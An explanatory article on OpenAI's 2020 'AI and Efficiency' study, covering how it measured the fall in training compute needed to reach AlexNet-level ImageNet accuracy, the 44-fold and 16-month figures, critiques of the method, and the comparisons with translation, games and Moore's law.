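# OpenAI's 2020 "AI and Efficiency" analysis: how it was measured, what it found and how it was received

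## What did OpenAI set out to measure, and why?

"AI and Efficiency" is a 2020 analysis by OpenAI of how much computation it takes to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to a fixed standard of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months.

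OpenAI published a short post about the analysis on its website on 5 May 2020 and the full paper on the preprint server arXiv on 8 May. Hernandez led the research, and Brown helped with the first experiments, scoping and debugging. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) credit the work to OpenAI's Foresight team in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the interview, Hernandez described the team as mostly former physicists who study the science underlying machine learning and its large-scale trends, to give policymakers, companies and people considering work on AI a firmer basis for their decisions.

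### AlexNet and the cost of training it

ImageNet is a large public collection of photographs, each labeled with what it shows. A classifier guesses the label of a photograph, and its top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, in 2012. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that until then experts had built image-recognition systems by hand from rules of thumb. AlexNet had a simpler design, needed fewer people, and beat the older systems by something like 10 or 15 percentage points. It started the continuing wave of interest in neural networks.

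Hernandez and Brown defined "AlexNet-level performance" as a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, the score that a re-implementation of AlexNet reached. They chose this target because many people still cared about ImageNet in 2020, so a target set in 2012 gave them many years to study.

Training the network means showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers so that its guesses improve. One pass through all of the training images, about 1.28 million, is an epoch. Almost all of the work is arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

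OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the forerunner of the efficiency study, calculates how much computation it took to train the original AlexNet. The network performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs for each picture, and each pair counts as two operations. The total is tripled because the network also runs backwards after each prediction to work out its corrections. Over 1.2 million pictures and 90 epochs, this comes to a little under 500 quadrillion FLOP. The machine, which Hernandez compared to "somebody's souped-up gaming rig", did that in five to six days with two graphics cards.

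### What "AI and Compute" left unmeasured

In "AI and Compute", which OpenAI published on 16 May 2018, Hernandez and Dario Amodei had studied the simpler question of how much compute the largest AI systems use in training. They examined well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months.

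They counted operations directly where a publication gave enough detail, as with AlexNet. Elsewhere they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, assuming that a graphics chip uses about a third of its capacity for useful arithmetic. For AlexNet, the two methods agree to within 10%. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a factor of 300,000.

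Faster chips explained only part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. That is roughly the pace of Moore's law, which Hernandez and Brown take to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. The steep growth after 2012 has since slowed somewhat. As of November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

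The 2018 analysis named three drivers of progress in AI: algorithms, data and compute. It measured compute because that is the only one of the three that is easy to count. But a graph of compute cannot show whether a new system beats an old one because its designers had a better idea or because they ran an old idea on a hundred times as many chips. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that this question shaped the work that followed. With compute well measured, he said, the uncertainty lay in algorithms and data, and the task was to find the best available measure of those.

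Researchers disagreed widely about how much AI progress to expect. Hernandez thought the two sides were talking past each other, because one was discussing what AI might do in the future and the other what it could do now. He and Brown wanted numbers that both sides could use and that would be meaningful to ministers and economists. They also wanted to credit good ideas produced on small budgets. Much of that work comes from universities, which could not match the compute of industrial labs.

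### Higher scores at unknown cost

Machine learning researchers customarily reported progress as a higher score on a standard test, such as one more percentage point of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. They usually did not mention how much computation the improvement required. Hernandez and Brown give several reasons why such results, even taken together, do not provide a measure of progress.

One is that the units differ. Image classifiers have accuracy, translation systems have BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), and game players have Elo ratings, and nobody knows how many BLEU points equal one point of accuracy. Even within a single unit, equal gains are not equally hard. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, because the first cuts the errors about 500-fold and the second does not quite halve them. Tests also become less useful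 once machines reach human level, which is happening faster and faster. By the authors' count, that took 15 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

The most serious problem is that a higher score may come partly from a better algorithm and partly from more compute, and readers can't separate the two if a paper reports only the score. Authors have little reason to separate them because, as Hernandez remarked in the interview, a new algorithm is the most prestigious explanation for a better result. Hernandez, who had earlier worked as a data scientist at the streaming company Twitch, called AI progress "one of the fuzzier things I've ever tried to measure".

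### Fixing the score and counting the cost

The authors took their answer from an older part of computer science. Every correct sorting algorithm, for example, produces the same ordered list, so computer scientists compare these algorithms by the number of steps they take. For a list of *n* items, the number of steps grows with *n*² for many simple methods, but on average with *n* log *n* for quicksort, a standard method from the early 1960s. Sorting a million items therefore takes about a trillion steps with the simple methods and about 20 million with quicksort.

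Neural networks do not allow quite the same analysis. A classifier never reaches a perfect answer, and there is no counterpart to the length of the list, no single number for how hard it is to recognise a dog. So nobody can derive a formula for the cost. What one can do is choose a level of performance, hold it fixed, and count the training compute that successive networks need to reach it. This is what Hernandez and Brown mean by algorithmic efficiency: the less training compute a network needs for a given level of performance, the more efficient it is. In symbols,

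efficiency gain = (training compute of the old network) ÷ (training compute of the new network), both at the same performance.

If an old network needs 100 units of compute to reach the target and one from four years later needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold, which means it doubled every two years. "Algorithm" here covers both the design of the network and the way it learns. Data, the remaining driver, does not affect the comparison because every network in the main experiment learns from the same ImageNet pictures.

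Hernandez and Brown measured the compute used to train a network, rather than to run it, because they cared more about what systems it is possible to build than about what those systems cost to run. For a successful product, running costs exceed training costs because, as OpenAI notes, they grow with use while training is paid for once. Measuring training therefore suits a study of the research frontier, but it makes the headline figure a poor guide to the price of AI services. The authors' evidence on running costs is more relevant to that price, though much thinner.

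Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency in floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than dollars. Institutions ultimately care about dollars, but dollar costs can fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips, competition between the companies that rent out computers, or programmers who waste less of a chip's capacity. In DAWNBench, a contest to train an image classifier to about 93% top-5 accuracy as cheaply as possible, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of FLOP needed to reach roughly the same target fell only tenfold, and that took about four years. Most of the dollar saving therefore came from factors other than better algorithms.

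Training time has a similar defect, because a laboratory can shorten it by running more chips in parallel. The authors also considered counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, but in their experience arithmetic limited research more often than memory or communication between chips did. Using FLOP also allowed them to combine their result with that of "AI and Compute", which used the same unit.

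### Earlier evidence from other software

Researchers had compared software progress with hardware progress before 2020. The broadest precedent was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers programs for logical satisfiability problems, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that in many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware.

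That range depends a good deal on judgement. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, but to work out software's share, one has to estimate how many points a doubling of computer speed is worth and attribute the rest to software. In factoring, the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing power behind the records had also grown ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not say how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Grace also warned that the figures were often "optimistic rather than representative". People notice and report on problems where progress is fast, and things that are easy to measure may improve faster than things that are not. Some of the physics data came from a document that argued for more spending on physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown repeat the warning and conclude only that algorithms and hardware can matter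 on a similar scale.

Unlike the other fields in Grace's survey, machine learning seemed to be making less and less progress, with "steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy. But percentage accuracy tends to make late progress look small, and Grace cautioned that whether a field appears to speed up or slow down depends heavily on the measure.

The cleanest precedent was a benchmark for mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test from late 2007 on 1,892 real problems from universities and industry. Robert Bixby ran twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on identical machines, so any speed-up had to come from the software. Each problem had a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over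 eight hours). He multiplied the typical speed-ups from each version to the next and got a factor of more than 29,000. One 1998 release alone accounted for a factor of ten, after its developers built in some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored.

Later tests of a rival solver, Gurobi, added another factor of 16.2. Hernandez and Brown joined the two series, plotted them by release date, and found that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, compared with a gain of about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. The combined speedup, 29,000 times 16.2, is about 470,000-fold, or nearly 19 doublings, which is consistent with that rate. But Hernandez and Brown constructed the long trend themselves, because the test on 1,892 problems stopped at the 2007 version of CPLEX and the later gains were measured separately.

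Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi and so had an incentive to show large improvements. However, the time limit shrinks the measured gain, because a problem that an old solver might have needed a month to finish was recorded as taking 30,000 seconds. Hernandez and Brown add that they knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period, so the benchmark shows what is possible rather than what is typical. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, were more critical of the literature as a whole. They argued that bold claims about algorithmic progress had often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems, and reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to get a wider view.

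Grace ended the 2013 report with a list of ways to improve on it. One was to obtain historical algorithms and run them on modern hardware, which would separate the contributions of software and hardware. Bixby had done this for solvers, and Hernandez and Brown did something close to it for image classifiers.

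## How was the 44-fold fall measured, and how firm is it?

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, the newest from 2019. They trained all but one of the 16 themselves, mostly using versions that other programmers had rewritten for PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks. They took MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two designs meant for phones, from other public code. They did not train EfficientNet, a 2019 design from Google, and got its numbers from correspondence with its authors. EfficientNet needed the least compute to train to AlexNet's level, so the 44-fold figure depends on those numbers.

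### Training to a common target

OpenAI trained each network on ImageNet for 90 epochs, counted the epochs it took to match AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy, and multiplied that count by the number of arithmetic operations in each epoch.

The authors mostly used PyTorch's suggested settings. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the network's internal numbers. It started at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG. It then shrank a thousandfold over the run for every network except AlexNet. The authors also tested three starting rates and three amounts of shrinkage on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested values did best.

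They did little other tuning, and several of their versions scored lower than the original publications reported. Their ResNet-50 reached 92.8% top-5 accuracy, compared with the published 93.3%, and their VGG-11 reached 86.8%, compared with 93.0%.

### The arithmetic

The calculation for each network is

training compute = epochs × FLOP per image × 1.28 million images × 3.

The 3 again allows for the backward pass, which takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's notes on estimating compute. For AlexNet and for EfficientNet-b0, the smallest member of the EfficientNet family, this gives:

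- AlexNet: 90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 3 = 2.66 × 10¹⁷
- EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 0.39 billion × 1.28 million × 3 = 6.0 × 10¹⁵

Dividing the first by the second gives 44.

The paper's appendix contains two errors. The printed formula omits the factor of 3, although the results include it. The column of results is labelled "teraflop/s-days", but its values are in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations, so AlexNet needed about 3.1 of them, not the 266.1 in the column. The public data table that accompanied the study, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, has the correct values, 3.1 for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet.

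The software used to count the operations counts each multiply-and-add pair as one "FLOP", according to its GitHub page. Counting the two operations separately doubles AlexNet's total to about 5.3 × 10¹⁷, close to the figure of a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ in "AI and Compute". The ratio stays the same because the change affects both networks equally.

### The record holders

Each of six networks, including AlexNet itself, took the least training compute to reach AlexNet-level performance when it appeared. Hernandez and Brown split each network's efficiency gain into two factors, fewer epochs and less arithmetic per epoch, which multiply to give the total.

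| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
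| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet but needs so many fewer epochs that it uses less compute overall. ShuffleNet needs more epochs than GoogLeNet but makes up for it by using very little compute in each one. EfficientNet-b0 does almost three times as much arithmetic per picture as ShuffleNet but needs only a fifth or a sixth as many epochs.

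The trend follows only the best network at each date, and most of the others did much worse. To reach AlexNet's score, VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet and Wide ResNet-50 needed 16% more. ResNet-50, a 2015 design that became a standard point of comparison, needed nearly twice as much as GoogLeNet. Eight of the 15 newer networks were less than four times as efficient as AlexNet. No network in the sample improved on GoogLeNet for two and a half years. The next ones to do so were built for phones, and their designers wanted few operations per picture for reasons unrelated to training compute.

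Following the best network is reasonable if the question is how little compute somebody could have used to reach the target, but it means the 44-fold figure describes the frontier rather than the typical new design. OpenAI also suspected that it had missed some records, which could only make the total gain larger, and invited researchers to submit them.

### What made training cheaper

Hernandez and Brown credit five ideas. Sparsity connects each part of a network to only some of the others, which reduces computation. Batch normalization rescales the signals between layers to keep them in a steady range during training. Residual connections carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. The other two are choosing a network of the right size for the target, and architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs automatically.

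The researchers give rough numbers for some of these. GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, so "AI and Efficiency" credits sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. If sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections together explain ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, the last two account for a factor of 5.8. The researchers attribute EfficientNet's further 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet to architecture search. To test the effect of size, they reduced ResNet-50's depth, width and image resolution to suit the easier target, and it then reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.

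The authors acknowledge that this evidence is weak. A thorough study would remove one feature at a time from the successful networks, holding size constant, and measure the effect of each removal. They did a little of this. For example, they could not get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalization, which shows that the design depends on it but doesn't give a factor for its contribution to the gain. Otherwise they relied largely on what each network's designers had said, and designers have an incentive to stress whatever is new. The gains may also combine in ways that are hard to predict, so the separate factors might not multiply to 44.

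Their own figures also cast doubt on the idea that GoogLeNet's gain was simply a saving from sparse connections, because the gain came entirely from needing fewer epochs, while the arithmetic per picture went up. They also give architecture search too much credit. Tan and Le (2019) attribute EfficientNet's results to better architectures, better scaling and "better training settings that are customized for EfficientNet".

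### How far the figure depends on the authors' choices

The target accuracy is AlexNet's final score, so the comparison counts the compute used in all 90 epochs of its training, including a long stretch at the end in which it barely improved. It had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs. Hernandez and Brown point out that if AlexNet's creators had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. They saw no way to remove this problem without making the measurement much harder to explain.

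The learning rate matters more. PyTorch's default schedule holds the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cuts it to a tenth. Under that schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so their epoch counts mostly reflected the timing of the cut. OpenAI therefore used a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept its originally published stepped schedule. Final accuracy hardly changed, but the measured gains often rose by a factor of two to four. GoogLeNet, for example, needed 8 epochs on the smooth schedule, which gave a 4.3-fold gain. If it had needed 31, the gain would have been about 1.1-fold.

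Smoothing the schedule was sensible, since a method that returns 31 for every network measures very little. But OpenAI made the change to help early learning after seeing the first results, and applied it only to the newer networks. Some of the gain at the middle points of the trend therefore comes from the schedule.

Hernandez and Brown trained 15 networks with nearly the same recipe, but EfficientNet had its own. Tan and Le used a different method of adjusting the network's weights, added automatically altered copies of the training pictures, and lowered the learning rate in small steps every 2.4 epochs. The last step of the trend, from 25-fold to 44-fold, therefore combines the gains from a better network and a better training recipe. Both count as algorithmic progress under the study's definition, but nobody can tell from these data how much ShuffleNet, the older network in the comparison,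 would have gained from EfficientNet's recipe.

The figure of four epochs is also coarse, because it is a whole number and a fifth epoch would have reduced the total gain to about 36-fold. Mingxing Tan obtained the figure by running an experiment for OpenAI that cut the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, from five epochs to one.

The target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, set by the re-implemented AlexNet, is less worrying than it looks. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, almost four points higher, but the two scores come from different tests. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of that paper, gives 83.0% as the score on the test pictures of a 2010 contest, with the network's guesses averaged over ten overlapping cut-outs of each picture. Hernandez and Brown gave every network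 a single central cut-out. Their AlexNet could not have reached 83.0% under those conditions, so a target that high would have left the trend without a starting point.

### The cost of the search

The count covers only the final training run. It leaves out failed attempts, tuning and, in EfficientNet's case, the automated search that produced the design. OpenAI estimated in "AI and Compute" that an earlier search of this kind, which tried 12,800 networks, took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much as training AlexNet.

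Whether this is a flaw depends on how the number is used. A laboratory that downloads the EfficientNet design does not have to repeat the search, so it needs to count only the final training run. An estimate of the compute needed to make progress would have to include the search. Hernandez and Brown list the omission among the study's main limitations, and add that it can also hide savings in compute, because some improvements make networks easier to tune.

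The search also optimized for FLOP, the unit the study used to compare networks. Tan and Le's program scored each candidate on its accuracy and its FLOP per picture, with a target of 400 million. Tan and Le chose FLOP over running time because they weren't designing for a particular chip. It is therefore not surprising that the resulting network does well when networks are compared by FLOP.

### Reasons to think 44 is too low

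Hernandez and Brown believe that, on balance, their figure understates progress. Their largest reason is that it gives AlexNet no credit for reaching a level of accuracy that no earlier system had reached at any price. The others concern the experiment itself:

- Designers tune their networks for final accuracy, so only AlexNet was really optimized for AlexNet-level performance. More tuning of the newer networks for this target could only have widened the gap.
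- As the authors understand it, the re-implemented AlexNet started from better initial values than the original did, which flatters the old network.
- Newer systems can calculate with less precise numbers, which makes each operation cheaper.
- Programmers have learned to use more of a graphics chip's capacity.

The point about tuning is good, although the smooth schedule and the shortened warm-up had already provided some tuning. The last two are real savings, but a FLOP count is meant to exclude them.

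Some evidence on the use of chips points the other way. Many efficient networks save arithmetic with depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate small filter to each layer of the image data instead of combining all the layers at once. Tan and Le (2021) found in *EfficientNetV2* that these convolutions often don't make full use of modern chips. When they put ordinary convolutions back into the early stages of one EfficientNet, the FLOP per picture rose by two thirds, from 4.5 to 7.5 billion, yet the network processed pictures about 39% faster on a graphics chip.

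*ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which describes one of the record holders, had already called FLOP an "indirect" measure, because it ignores the time a chip spends fetching data and how much work the chip can do in parallel. A table in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) shows that EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth of ResNet-50's arithmetic per picture but classified pictures slightly more slowly on the same graphics chip, with a throughput of 510 against 536. The throughput figures are for running a trained network, and training may differ. Still, a 44-fold fall in FLOP does not imply a 44-fold fall in hours on a given machine.

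### From 44-fold to 16 months

A factor of 44 is about 5.5 doublings. OpenAI's data table dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet to 28 May 2019, almost exactly seven years apart, which gives a doubling time of 15.4 months. One table in the paper lists the period as six years, which would give about 13 months. The paper states 16 months without showing the calculation. A straight line fitted through all six record holders on a logarithmic scale gives about 15.8 months, so the authors may have used a similar method.

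The doubling time is much less sensitive than the 44-fold gain. Stopping AlexNet at 62 epochs cuts the gain by almost a third, from 44 to 30, but only lengthens the doubling time from 15.4 to about 17 months. The true doubling time would be two years only if the true gain were 11-fold instead of 44-fold. Using a different method changes the estimate more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and estimated a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25.

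### A harder target, and the cost of running a network

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend heavily on the accuracy level they had picked, so they did what they call a "shallow investigation" of a second level, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1, the next size up from b0, reached it in 71 epochs, again according to its developers. Hernandez and Brown report a 10-fold gain over four years, with a doubling time of 17 months, and say they were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months for the first level.

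The 10-fold gain and the 17-month doubling time do not match. A 10-fold gain over four years is a doubling every 14 months. If ResNet-50 needed its full 90 epochs at 3.86 billion FLOP per picture, and EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs at 0.70 billion, the gain is 7-fold, which over four years gives 17 months. OpenAI's data table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, a ratio of 23, next to a stated gain of 10. The 0.75 is close to what the formula gives without its factor of 3. The check therefore supports a halving of compute roughly every 14 to 17 months at the harder target, but it uses only two networks, and the near-perfect match with 16 months is partly luck.

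There are also only two comparisons for the compute needed to run a trained network. A half-width version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet in 2017 with 18 times fewer operations per image, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months over five years. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer operations after three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months. Hernandez and Brown suggest that efficiency may improve at similar rates for training and running networks, but note that they have few data points.

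The 18 is a theoretical figure from *ShuffleNet* (2017). In tests on a phone chip, the new network ran about 13 times faster than AlexNet. *ShuffleNet* also reports that cutting a network's arithmetic to a quarter usually made it only about 2.6 times faster, because the time spent on fetching data from memory and other overheads did not shrink in proportion.

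## What did it find for translation and games, and did algorithms outpace Moore's law?

Hernandez and Brown also looked for efficiency gains in translation and games. They compared the compute used by an older system with that used by a newer one that matched its performance. They trained no new models and relied on compute totals that other researchers had published or OpenAI had estimated.

| Older system | Newer system | Task | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
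|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | English–French translation | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | English–French translation | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2 | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

All four rates are much faster than the doubling every 16 months for image classification. But each comes from only two systems, so it depends heavily on which two are compared. Between MobileNet and ShuffleNet, for example, the efficiency record on ImageNet nearly doubled in eleven weeks.

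### Translation

Seq2Seq is a 2014 design in which one network reads a sentence and a second writes the translation. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le described it in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), later became the basis of most large language models. The calculation is

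4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61.

The first number is Seq2Seq's training compute, and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ is the compute for the full training run of the smaller, "base" Transformer. The 0.20 is there because the Transformer's developers reported that it matched Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through that run.

The Seq2Seq total covers five networks. In "AI and Compute", OpenAI had estimated that training one took 7.3 to 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sutskever and colleagues trained five from different random starting points and combined their predictions, which scored 34.8 BLEU, while a single network scored 30.6. Counting all five is correct if the target is 34.8, but training five copies is an inefficient way to raise the score. With one Seq2Seq network as the baseline and 30.6 as the target, the same figures show only that the gain was at least 11-fold. It was probably larger, because the Transformer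 would have passed 30.6 before it reached 34.8.

Another inconsistency works in the opposite direction. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the Transformer's operations by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and each chip's estimated speed. OpenAI usually assumes that chips use only a third of their capacity for useful arithmetic, and its 2018 figure for the Transformer, about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, is a third of what Vaswani and colleagues give for their larger model. If the base model's total is too high by the same factor, the gain is about 180-fold.

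The Transformer also trained on more data than Seq2Seq, 36 million sentence pairs compared with 12 million, whereas every network in the ImageNet experiment trained on the same images. OpenAI placed no restrictions on training data in its public table of translation results. The 61-fold gain may therefore come partly from data as well as algorithms.

GNMT is Google's 2016 translation system, and the larger Transformer matched its 39.92 BLEU 68% of the way through training:

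1.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) = 9.

Both totals come from *Attention Is All You Need* and use the same method, which makes this ratio more consistent than the first. (The appendix says the 68% refers to the base Transformer reaching Seq2Seq's level. That must be a copying slip, because the base model finished at 38.1 BLEU and never reached GNMT's score.)

### Go and Dota 2

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are programs from the company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against themselves. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

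4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 = 8.

This figure is unreliable, partly because there was more than one version of AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared AlphaZero with a version trained for three days. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero became stronger still after 40 days. Hernandez and Brown do not say which version the 4.4 refers to. If it combines the compute of the 40-day run with the strength of the three-day version, the gain is much too high.

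The AlphaZero paper's training figures for Go also changed between versions. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, pointed out that the first version gives 34 hours and 21 million games, while the 2018 version gives 13 days and 140 million games for the same 700,000 steps. OpenAI published "AI and Compute" in May 2018, before the second version came out. If its estimate relied on the first version, the nearly sevenfold increase in games would cancel most of the eightfold gain.

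Even the one-year period is doubtful. The two journal articles came out about a year apart, but the AlphaZero preprint appeared on 5 December 2017, only seven weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that training OpenAI Five took 770 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 1,000 teraflop/s-days). They then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and game version. Rerun took 150 petaflop/s-days to train, about a fifth as much, and won more than 98% of its games against the original.

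During the original ten-month run, the team changed the code, the network or the game about every two weeks and carried the partly trained network over each time. The game's publisher also kept releasing new versions, one of which the team adopted eight days before the match with OG. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the changing game accounts for some of the extra compute, but they can't say how much. Berner and colleagues add that nobody could have trained Rerun first, because it used lessons from the original run. Some of those lessons are algorithmic progress, but the fivefold saving also includes the compute the original run spent adapting to a changing game.

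The paper gives the period as two months and OpenAI's post gives it as three. The Dota report is inconsistent about when Rerun's training ended. It gives the training dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, ending two months after the match, but also gives the duration as two months, which would put the end in mid-July. Neither period is a sensible basis for a 25-day doubling time, since the improvements had built up over the whole ten months.

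Hernandez and Brown place the Go and Dota figures in "a different regime", because each came largely from one research group over a short time. They still give the figures some weight, noting that AlphaZero's eightfold gain would need only another threefold gain over the next five years to beat the rate for images. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on future progress that they had not observed. The translation results are decent evidence that efficiency also rose quickly in a second field, but the game results add very little.

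### The comparison with Moore's law

OpenAI's announcement compared the 44-fold gain from algorithms with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law. The 11-fold figure comes from doubling every two years for seven years, since 2^3.5 is about 11.

The 44-fold gain is a reduction in the number of operations, so none of it came from better chips. A commenter on *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay about the OpenAI result, asked whether an 11-fold contribution from hardware left only a fourfold one for software. Another correctly replied that Moore's law makes each operation cheaper but does not change how many operations an algorithm needs. The two gains multiply, so if training takes 44 times fewer operations and each costs 11 times less, the whole run costs about 480 times less.

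The 480-fold gain is hypothetical because Hernandez and Brown calculated the 11-fold hardware contribution from the original, long-observed rate of Moore's law instead of measuring it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the real trend in computation per dollar had recently slowed. If the price of an operation had halved only every three years, hardware would have contributed a factor of 5, and the combined gain would be about 220-fold. Comparing algorithms with the original rate is therefore a harder test than comparing them with the slower trend.

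Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. This 600-fold reduction is for a different task and includes savings from every source.

In the DAWNBench contest, the cost of training an image classifier fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, which shows how much changes in dollar cost can differ from changes in the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 entry to September 2017. Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the official list of entries, dates it to September 2018 and the $2,323 starting entry to October 2017, so the paper's date must be a misprint. The list also includes a second starting entry from October 2017, which cost $1,113. Measured from that entry, the cost fell 88-fold.

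Both starting entries used ResNet-152, while the $12.60 entry used ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family that needs about a third of the arithmetic per picture. Part of the saving therefore came from choosing a smaller existing network. The contest's organisers credited the early improvements in time and cost to a mix of hardware, software and algorithms.

Shorter training time doesn't mean lower cost either. In September 2018, the same month as the $12.60 entry, another team trained a ResNet-50 in 18 minutes for $118. The $12.60 run took two hours and 45 minutes, so the other run was about nine times faster but cost about nine times as much. A FLOP count can be a fair guide to time when the hardware stays the same. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that savings in FLOP and time were closely matched among record holders in the NanoGPT speedruns, a contest to train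 a small language model as fast as possible.

### Effective compute

OpenAI concluded in the post that, for AI tasks with high recent investment, algorithmic progress had "yielded more gains than classical hardware efficiency". In the paper, Hernandez and Brown wrote that they were uncertain whether hardware or algorithms had the bigger impact on the largest experiments. These statements may not conflict, because they seem to use "hardware" in different ways.

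The post compares a 44-fold gain from algorithms with the 11-fold fall in the price of an operation that Moore's law would have produced. The largest experiments also benefited from bigger budgets and from running more chips at once. "AI and Compute" had found a 300,000-fold increase in the compute they used. Six years of Moore's law accounts for a factor of 8, which leaves a factor of about 37,500 for spending and parallel computing. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* similarly estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The measured gain from algorithms looks small next to the 300,000-fold increase, and Hernandez and Brown are uncertain which contributed more only because they think their measurement misses much of the progress in algorithms.

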